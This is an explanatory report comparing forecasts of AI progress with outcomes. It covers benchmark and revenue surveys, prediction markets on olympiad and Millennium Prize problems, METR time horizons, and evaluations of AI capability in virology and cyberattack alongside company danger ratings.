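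| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.7 bits |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.6 bits |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 1.7 bits |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The first two outcomes were settled in early 2025, when OpenAI rated Deep Research medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini medium for autonomy. The weapons question is less clear because OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues expected that they would not be able to settle it. Epoch AI later recorded a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard for a high rating.

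A model could meet that standard by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving people with basic training enough help to create a threat. Many respondents doubted that AI would devise new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI considered them right about that, but they were wrong about how much AI would help people with little training.

All three settled questions therefore came out as "yes". If the questions were independent, the median probabilities would imply a 12% chance of this. General progress in AI probably raised all three ratings, so the real chance was higher and the results are only mild evidence that respondents underestimated dangerous skills. The ratings also depend on the company's own tests and decisions.

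The survey's largest underestimate was of revenue. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The actual gain was 2.3 times the forecast gain, a higher ratio than for any of the five benchmarks. Only 57.7% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

The starting figure was again too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual revenue.

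Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected the share to rise from less than 0.5% to 2%, but it was about 0.6%.

### Individual scorecards

The researcher Ajeya Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced, and finished third. When she reviewed them in the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, and far too little revenue growth. The conventional wisdom is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world usefulness. Cotra felt she had done this in earlier years, but this time her errors were mostly the reverse.

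Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, also published their results. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3, and Vollmer ranked 8th among the 275 who forecast later. The 31-place gap between their overall ranks suggests how much seeing o3's results helped.

All three did particularly well on Cybench. Their worst forecasts were also about benchmarks, but these overestimated progress. Vollmer expected too much in software repair, and Larsen and Kokotajlo expected too much in AI research engineering. The same expectation of fast AI progress made some of their forecasts better and others worse.

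People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but were slightly less accurate on average. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project separately published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. As in the survey, software repair scores rose more slowly than forecast and revenue grew faster, although some of the same people made both sets of forecasts and the faulty SWE-bench problems affect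 both.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covered FrontierMath Tier 4, general AI ability, software work, remote work, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The prediction site Manifold opened markets with matching questions, and their prices show what traders expected near the start of the year. The medians below assume traders spread their probability evenly within each range of answers.

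| Question for the end of 2026 | Traders' median | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 64% in February | 97.6% in September |
| Highest Epoch Capabilities Index | About 172 in March | 167 in September |
| Doubling time of AI's time horizon | About 3.9 months in March | Open until the end of the year |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | About 30% in February | Open until the end of the year |

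In February, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 4% chance that the final score would be 90% or more. In May the probability was still 4%, although one trader had noted that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of the problems and that all models together had solved 20 of 48. If the resolver accepts GPT-6 Astra's score, the surprise will be 4.6 bits. The rules allow Epoch AI's corrected problem set if it is comparably difficult, but the AI must cost no more than people would for the same work.

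General ability has stayed much closer to forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave probabilities centred a little above 170. Cotra's median forecast was 169, up 15 points from the top score of 154 at the start of the year. By September, Epoch AI had given GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, so the top score had risen 13 of those 15 points with more than three months left.

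These two results are the best evidence in either survey that mathematics advanced faster than general ability. Planned Obsolescence estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 is harder, so a model with that index score should have scored below 85% on it. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 with an index score slightly below 169. Epoch AI's later corrections to the problems may account for some of the gap.

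The agentic questions are harder to assess. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* depends on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. Cotra had forecast that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours by December, and by early March she considered this clearly too low. But METR needed new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so faster progress in software may be difficult to confirm.

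Forecasts about remote work were even less certain. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* concerns an index for which human evaluators compare AI's work on whole projects with people's work. Traders gave a 26% chance to a final score below 20% and a 15% chance to one of 60% or more, so few results would be very surprising.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding differ for the present as well as the future. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an internal Anthropic survey in April with an average of 4 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might stop them using it.

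Revenue appears to have exceeded forecasts again. Cotra's median for the same three companies was $110 billion by December 2026. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI was near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, the two companies together had already passed her figure, even without xAI.

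Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her 13 August assessment, made with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
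| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference from scratch | Unclear |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
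| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

Cotra judged mathematics "clearly well ahead" of her predictions, games a bit ahead, and video and logistics roughly on track. The outcome of the journal task was unclear. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the papers itself. Cotra considered the prediction "beaten in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

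This is a direct comparison by one person, but a small one. If Cotra was well calibrated, AI should complete about one of the five tasks she gave a 20% chance by the end of the year, so a single success in mathematics would not show that her probabilities were wrong. As she acknowledged, the tasks also favour AI in general. She chose them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

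## Long-range expert panels and prediction markets

In 2016 the typical machine learning researcher expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In 2025 an AI company reported a score higher than the best human score. Several long-range forecasts about mathematics missed by many years. But some forecasts depended on rules that no proof could satisfy quickly, and others came from only a dozen or two people who seldom updated their answers.

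### Surveys of machine learning researchers

The Putnam forecast comes from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports the results. The 352 respondents had all published at one of two leading conferences. Their median forecast was 33.8 years after the survey for the Putnam, and 43.4 years, or about 2059, for an AI that could routinely devise and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals.

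In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The exam had been public for almost a year, so it was a weaker test than a new exam would have been. Still, the median forecast was probably about 25 years too late.

The forecast about theorems is harder to judge. OpenAI's October 2026 release settled some well-known questions, but people had posed them, and the survey's milestone requires an AI that also decides what to prove.

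The researchers' answers depended heavily on wording. The survey asked some of them for the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. The second group's answers implied later dates. The survey also asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median forecast was 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for machines that could do every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116. The Putnam question is much more concrete than either of these, so wording probably affected its answers less.

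### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started a monthly survey with more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists give probabilities for events and ranges for quantities, and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

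A survey that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the 277 participants were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, with no separate group for mathematicians.

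The median expert gave a probability of 20.4% for 2030, and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040 the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Their professions probably do not explain this disagreement, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups across the panel's questions.

The panel also forecast the best score on the original FrontierMath problems, without Tier 4. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Among the experts, 23% gave a median forecast of at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. That share is not the probability of saturation, because an expert with a median of 85% could still see a good chance of a score above 90%.

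GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so it would almost certainly score above 75% on these problems too. The median expert's forecast was therefore probably about four years too late, and the 23% were closer.

### One superforecaster's reasoning

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave AI a 40% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, about twice the panel's median. He explained why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

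Mayland began with the rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were over. Mayland therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. He also noted that the institute took seven years to announce that the Poincaré conjecture had met its conditions.

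He then looked for a base rate for how often such problems had been solved. One of the seven had been solved in the 25 years since the institute chose them. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years would be about 18%, close to the panel's 20%. Mayland thought this rate was too high, because the problems had been open for about 100 years on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years would give the remaining six a chance of about 4% over five years. But this second rate is biased downwards, because the institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so the years before then could not include a solution.

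A statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. At the start of 2025 Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the statement was hype. He was surprised that the rest of the panel seemed to give it so little weight, though he thought some panelists might not have seen it and others might have been cautious because of the institute's rules. OpenAI, a rival, announced its Navier–Stokes result about 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

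Mayland also considered how he might be wrong. He could be underestimating AI by assuming that what is hard for people must be hard for machines, or overestimating it by believing too much of the hype. He guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating it. If he believed this, he arguably should have raised his forecast.

He expected mathematics to advance faster than the experts did, but he was less optimistic about self-driving cars. His median forecast was that they would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against the experts' 7.3%. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because self-driving companies have to expand city by city and deal with regulators in each.

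### When the panel's questions can resolve

None of the panel's Millennium questions could resolve "yes" in 2026, because the two-year wait had not passed for any of the new results. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", so Mayland's 2% forecast will receive an excellent score. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that AI had made no such breakthrough.

The 2030 question could resolve either way. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029, a year or more before the deadline. If the institute then takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, it will not announce its decision until 2034. That delay may be a poor guide, because independent checkers confirmed the Riemann proof within a day of its release. But the institute also requires that mathematicians generally accept the proof, and many want to understand the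 argument first.

The Clay Mathematics Institute could also change the timetable, because its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to award the prizes and to modify or interpret the rules. It might accept the Riemann proof as correct but refuse to pay a prize for work done partly by AI. The panel's organisers would then have to decide whether the problem counts as solved.

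They also need a ruling on whether AI "substantially assisted" the work. It did if five expert mathematicians in the field would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge's account of how far Claude outpaced him suggests that the Riemann proof would qualify. But the experts may find it hard to judge the originality of an argument that nobody fully understands.

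If the 2030 question resolves "yes", the median expert's surprise will be 2.3 bits and Mayland's 1.3. If it resolves "no", the expert's will be 0.3 bits and Mayland's 0.7. The more sceptical forecast could therefore score better even though the mathematics arrived four years before the deadline.

Before the Riemann proof, superforecasters interviewed by the same institute gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. They must have assumed or expected a looser rule than the panel's, since under the panel's rule the chance would have been close to zero. If the Riemann proof counts, their surprise is 3.3 bits, one bit more than the median expert's would be for a "yes" by 2030. The comparison is rough because forecasts for a few months and for five years test different beliefs.

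### Olympiad gold on Manifold

Prediction markets can react to news within hours, as Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* did in July 2024. The market was based on the wager between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and about 2,900 people traded in it. The price rose by 20 percentage points around the time someone posted about an online article, since retracted, reporting that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver level. A rise of 30 points appears beside a comment on the company's official announcement, though the two figures may overlap. The price was about 69% during this news.

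In July 2025, before the gold-medal results, traders put the chance of gold at only 45%, down from 69% after the silver result a year earlier. No olympiad had taken place in the meantime, so AI had not failed another attempt. Traders may have doubted that companies could reach gold within the contest's time limits, which the 2024 systems had exceeded. The earlier forecast proved better, since the gold carried 0.5 bits of surprise at 69% and 1.2 bits at 45%.

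Metaculus users made their largest correction two years before the silver result, when they brought their median date for gold forward by 14 years. The silver result changed the odds of meeting a particular deadline, but most of the change in the long-range forecast came before it.

The Manifold market also had a disputed deadline. Its creator changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024. The market would resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict what the two men would say as well as what AI could do.

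In a comment before the 2025 results, Christiano explained how he would judge the wager. Developers had to keep to its deadline and time limits and could not adjust their AI after seeing the problems. If a company did not disclose the running time and its system seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, which later mattered because OpenAI hired its own graders.

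Christiano also estimated that he would have raised his original 8% forecast to about 10% if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper. If it could attempt any past olympiad, he would have given a "much much higher probability". He disliked the idea of Yudkowsky claiming victory on a late attempt but did not think it would be unreasonable. In that case, he wrote, the two had been predicting different events.

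He attributed his low forecast partly to having overestimated at first how hard the olympiad was for AI, and said a wish to stay consistent had probably kept his final figure down. He thought a larger reason was that public progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

### Odds on the Riemann Hypothesis and other prize problems

Forecasting questions about the Millennium Prize Problems have different resolution criteria. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* requires an AI to produce a formally accepted proof. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* counts only a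 proof by OpenAI. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* does not mention AI in its title. Other Metaculus users forecast dates for each remaining problem, and Metaculus (2021) has separate questions on whether someone will prove the Navier–Stokes conjecture true or false.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | 58% | January 2025 | 182 |
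| AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 31% | July 2025 | 53 |
| Navier–Stokes conjecture proved false | Median 2081 | October 2025 | 12 |
| Riemann Hypothesis settled | Median December 2059 | November 2025 | 21 |
| OpenAI first to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% | April 2026 | 38 |
| AI solves one independently, with journal publication | Median December 2035 | June 2026 | 17 |

Metaculus forecasts could contradict each other. A 58% chance of another solution before 2028 implies a median date before 2028. But when 61 users forecast the date of the next solution, their median was July 2030 in October 2025 and September 2031 a month later. The 58% came from a larger group on a question that had already closed, so nobody could revise it. Neither figure can be taken as the view of forecasters in general.

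The 12 forecasters gave a median of 2081 for Navier–Stokes, 55 years after the two results of 2026, and put a quarter of their probability before February 2034. Their median partly reflects a belief about fluids as well as expectations about AI. The conjecture is that smooth flows stay smooth, and both 2026 results are examples of breakdown, so they would prove it false. Someone who was fairly sure that the conjecture was true would have given a very late date for a disproof, or none at all, even while expecting rapid progress in AI.

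The Riemann forecasts are easier to interpret, because most mathematicians already thought the hypothesis was true. According to Zvi, the expected date on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof in November. If these forecasts are comparable with the median of December 2059 from a year earlier, users made their estimate more than 20 years earlier in 12 months and were still about nine years too late. Zvi thought it slightly unfair to treat such medians as current, since many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. He assumed that users really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but still much later than 2026.

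The Manifold market on OpenAI shows the opposite danger, which is mistaking a reasonable forecast for a serious underestimate. The price was 5% in December 2025 and 3% in April 2026, and traders were right to consider the outcome unlikely, since OpenAI did not find the first proof. The price also depended on which company traders expected to succeed, so it did not measure their view of AI mathematics alone.

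Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* gave a 1% chance to a "yes" by the end of 2025. An AI could satisfy the question by writing out a proof that a person had found, but the Clay Institute had to accept the proof, and it waits two years before doing so. This made a "yes" almost impossible regardless of AI's ability.

AI models did no better at predicting the proof. In an exchange that Zvi reproduced, Claude gave a 0.05% probability of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later said its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since someone who asks about such a short period may have heard that something has already happened.

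A few people did better, including Matt Schwartz, who bet Daniel Litt at even odds in December 2024 that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. Those odds strongly favoured Litt at the time, since most forecasters would have put the probability far below 50%. Zvi pointed out that Litt could easily have hedged by betting elsewhere that there would be a proof. For example, if a market had offered "Yes" shares at 5 cents, $10 would have bought enough to pay out $200.

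In July 2026, another writer published an imaginary timeline in which the Riemann hypothesis was proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof. The same timeline has someone overturn the halting problem, a proven limit on what computers can decide, in February 2027, so its accuracy about the Riemann hypothesis is hard to attribute to skill.

After the Riemann proof in November 2026, traders also raised their estimates for P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In a real-money market, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. With 37 days left in 2026, traders gave a 16% chance to a verified resolution by the end of the year. The odds of a resolution before 2028 had risen about 19-fold, which would be justified if a Riemann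 proof in November 2026 was about 19 times as likely in a world where someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as in one where nobody does. Zvi considered the jump an overreaction, although he also thought 5% had been too low.

### The forecast for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus users became less optimistic about broader AI progress even as AI reached mathematics milestones. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Over the same period, AI disproved Erdős' unit distance conjecture and companies claimed perfect olympiad scores.

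Some of this delay can occur without any change of opinion. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening every month, their median date stays equally far ahead until the event happens, so it moves a month later every month. The median was 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. On this simple model, 11 of the 16 months of delay came from the passage of time and five from greater pessimism.

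Progress in mathematics did little to bring the date forward because the question's only mathematical condition is to match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The same system must also meet three other conditions. It must pass a particular kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, score at least 90% on a test of understanding what pronouns refer to, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

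AI passed that level of mathematics years ago, and getting better at proofs cannot help a system meet the other three conditions. The Turing test is based on the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held, and companies have little reason to run the video game test under the stated limits. Even the SAT condition is a problem for modern language models, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on more would not qualify even if it answered every question correctly.

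## When agentic and dangerous skills arrived

In April 2025, three months before AI reached olympiad gold, OpenAI's model o3 matched leading virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most forecasters had expected this result after 2030. AI also improved quickly at cyberattacks and long software tasks. OpenAI raised the danger ratings of its models within weeks of several of its mathematical results. The main exception was laboratory work, where AI helped beginners less than forecasters had expected.

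### The virology forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a July 2025 study of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and predicted when AI would gain those abilities.

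Most participants predicted that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments, until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that o3 already matched a group of top virologists. Matching a team is slightly easier than outperforming it, but this difference can hardly explain an error of five years or more. The institute thought AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about how to create biological threats.

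The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026. Together these figures limit how likely the result can have seemed. Suppose one expert held both views and gave the result a probability q. The overall risk is then an average of the risk with the result and the risk without it, r:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be negative, q is at most 20% and the surprise is at least 2.3 bits. If r was 0.25%, q was 4% and the surprise was 4.6 bits. Olympiad gold surprised the domain experts in the 2022 tournament by 3.5 bits. This suggests that the virology result was about as surprising as the gold medal, though the calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

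o3 had also exceeded forecasts in mathematics. Its December 2024 FrontierMath score was more than twice what earlier survey respondents had expected for the end of 2025. Biologists and people who follow AI benchmarks had therefore both underestimated the model, in subjects with little in common.

Participants thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

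### Beginners in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to test whether AI would help people do physical lab work, which a written test cannot show. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted three core tasks in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. They had the necessary materials but few instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

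In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

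The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with five successes among the 76 people without AI and four among the 77 with it, which are too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, the expected number of successes in the AI group would have been about 21, and a result as low as four would have been very unlikely.

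The virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. Their median forecasts with and without AI were 10 points apart and the superforecasters' were 8 points apart, so both groups expected AI to add about the same number of successes. The superforecasters' better results are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. If a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

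The median of 0.3% before the trial results is surprisingly low, because o3 had already matched the virologists, a result that experts in the earlier study had associated with a risk of 1.5%. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, since they had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Still, forecasters may have decided, once AI had passed the virology test, that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

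Other laboratory evidence is less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that the institute had tested this ability in a real laboratory. AI may be much better at writing instructions than at getting a beginner through eight weeks of practical work. If so, its progress in written biology would resemble its progress in mathematics, and progress in practical work would come later.

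### Longer software tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures time horizons. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

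The horizon measures the length of a task by how long a person would need to complete it, and the AI usually takes several times less. Completing more tasks of the same length does not increase the horizon. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A large batch of new proofs therefore need not show a longer horizon than a single proof.

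In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

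The experts had expected the horizon's growth to slow. Their forecast of an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. AISI calculated from METR's earlier results that the horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by the end of the year.

The panel's longer forecasts were even further from the trend. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.2 months after May, it would have reached eight hours around the end of October 2026. METR's current tasks may be too short to confirm this extrapolation. When METR added the Mythos result, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

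At least one professional observer of AI was also surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two successive generations of models exceeded its writer's expectations, the second even after he had taken account of the first. The tasks in the title are software engineering tasks whose results, like formal proofs, are easy to check. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. The dates implied by the horizons therefore apply to well-specified software work, and AI may take longer to do an ordinary programmer's job.

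### Cyberattack

AISI applies the same method to finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80% horizon for these tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and about 5.9 times as long at the second.

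Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. It also could not measure them precisely, because they could complete nearly all of the test's tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five.

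For these results, AISI limited how much text a model could process per task. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the results understate what an attacker could do with a higher limit. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

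AI Digest's 2025 survey is better evidence of surprise than AISI's trend line. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench by more than their combined median forecast fell short of progress in mathematics. AISI did not present its trend line as a prediction, so a model exceeding it does not show that a forecaster was wrong.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to them. Two years earlier, however, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber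 tasks.

### Mathematics and other skills on one scale

Time horizons can be used to compare mathematics with these skills, because any task can be measured by how long it takes a person. METR has extended its method to other fields and found similar exponential growth, but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

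AI was far behind in computer use compared with mathematics for a while. Epoch AI noted that people take a median of about 112 seconds to complete a task in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. At the time, the best systems completed only a little over 40% of the tasks. Math olympiad contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem, about 48 times as long, and in July 2025 AI solved five of six problems. The best OSWorld score reached the human level by the end of that year, about five months later.

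A similar comparison would put cyberattack about a year behind mathematics. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on cyberattack tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR tested in September 2025. Solving five of six olympiad problems is an 83% success rate on 90-minute tasks. Ninety minutes is about 5.6 times as long as 16 minutes, or two and a half doublings, which would take about a year at one doubling every 4.7 months.

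This probably overstates the gap, because the olympiad systems were experimental and may have used far more computing than AISI allowed. The 2025 olympiad paper also had an unusual number of easier problems. But many strong contestants would need more than 90 minutes to solve a hard olympiad problem, so such problems may count as longer tasks, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. A year is therefore a rough guess.

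### Danger ratings and mathematical results

Companies also use their own risk ratings to mark when dangerous skills arrive. OpenAI's current framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches the "High" level and even stronger ones at "Critical". A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

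The table pairs OpenAI's ratings with mathematical results from about the same time.

| Mathematics | Danger rating | Gap | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology and chemistry, 17 July 2025 | Days | No |
| Attempts at the First Proof research problems, 20 February 2026 | First model treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Less than three weeks | Apparently not |
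| Ten open problems, 1 August 2026 | Astra possibly Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | Six days | Yes |
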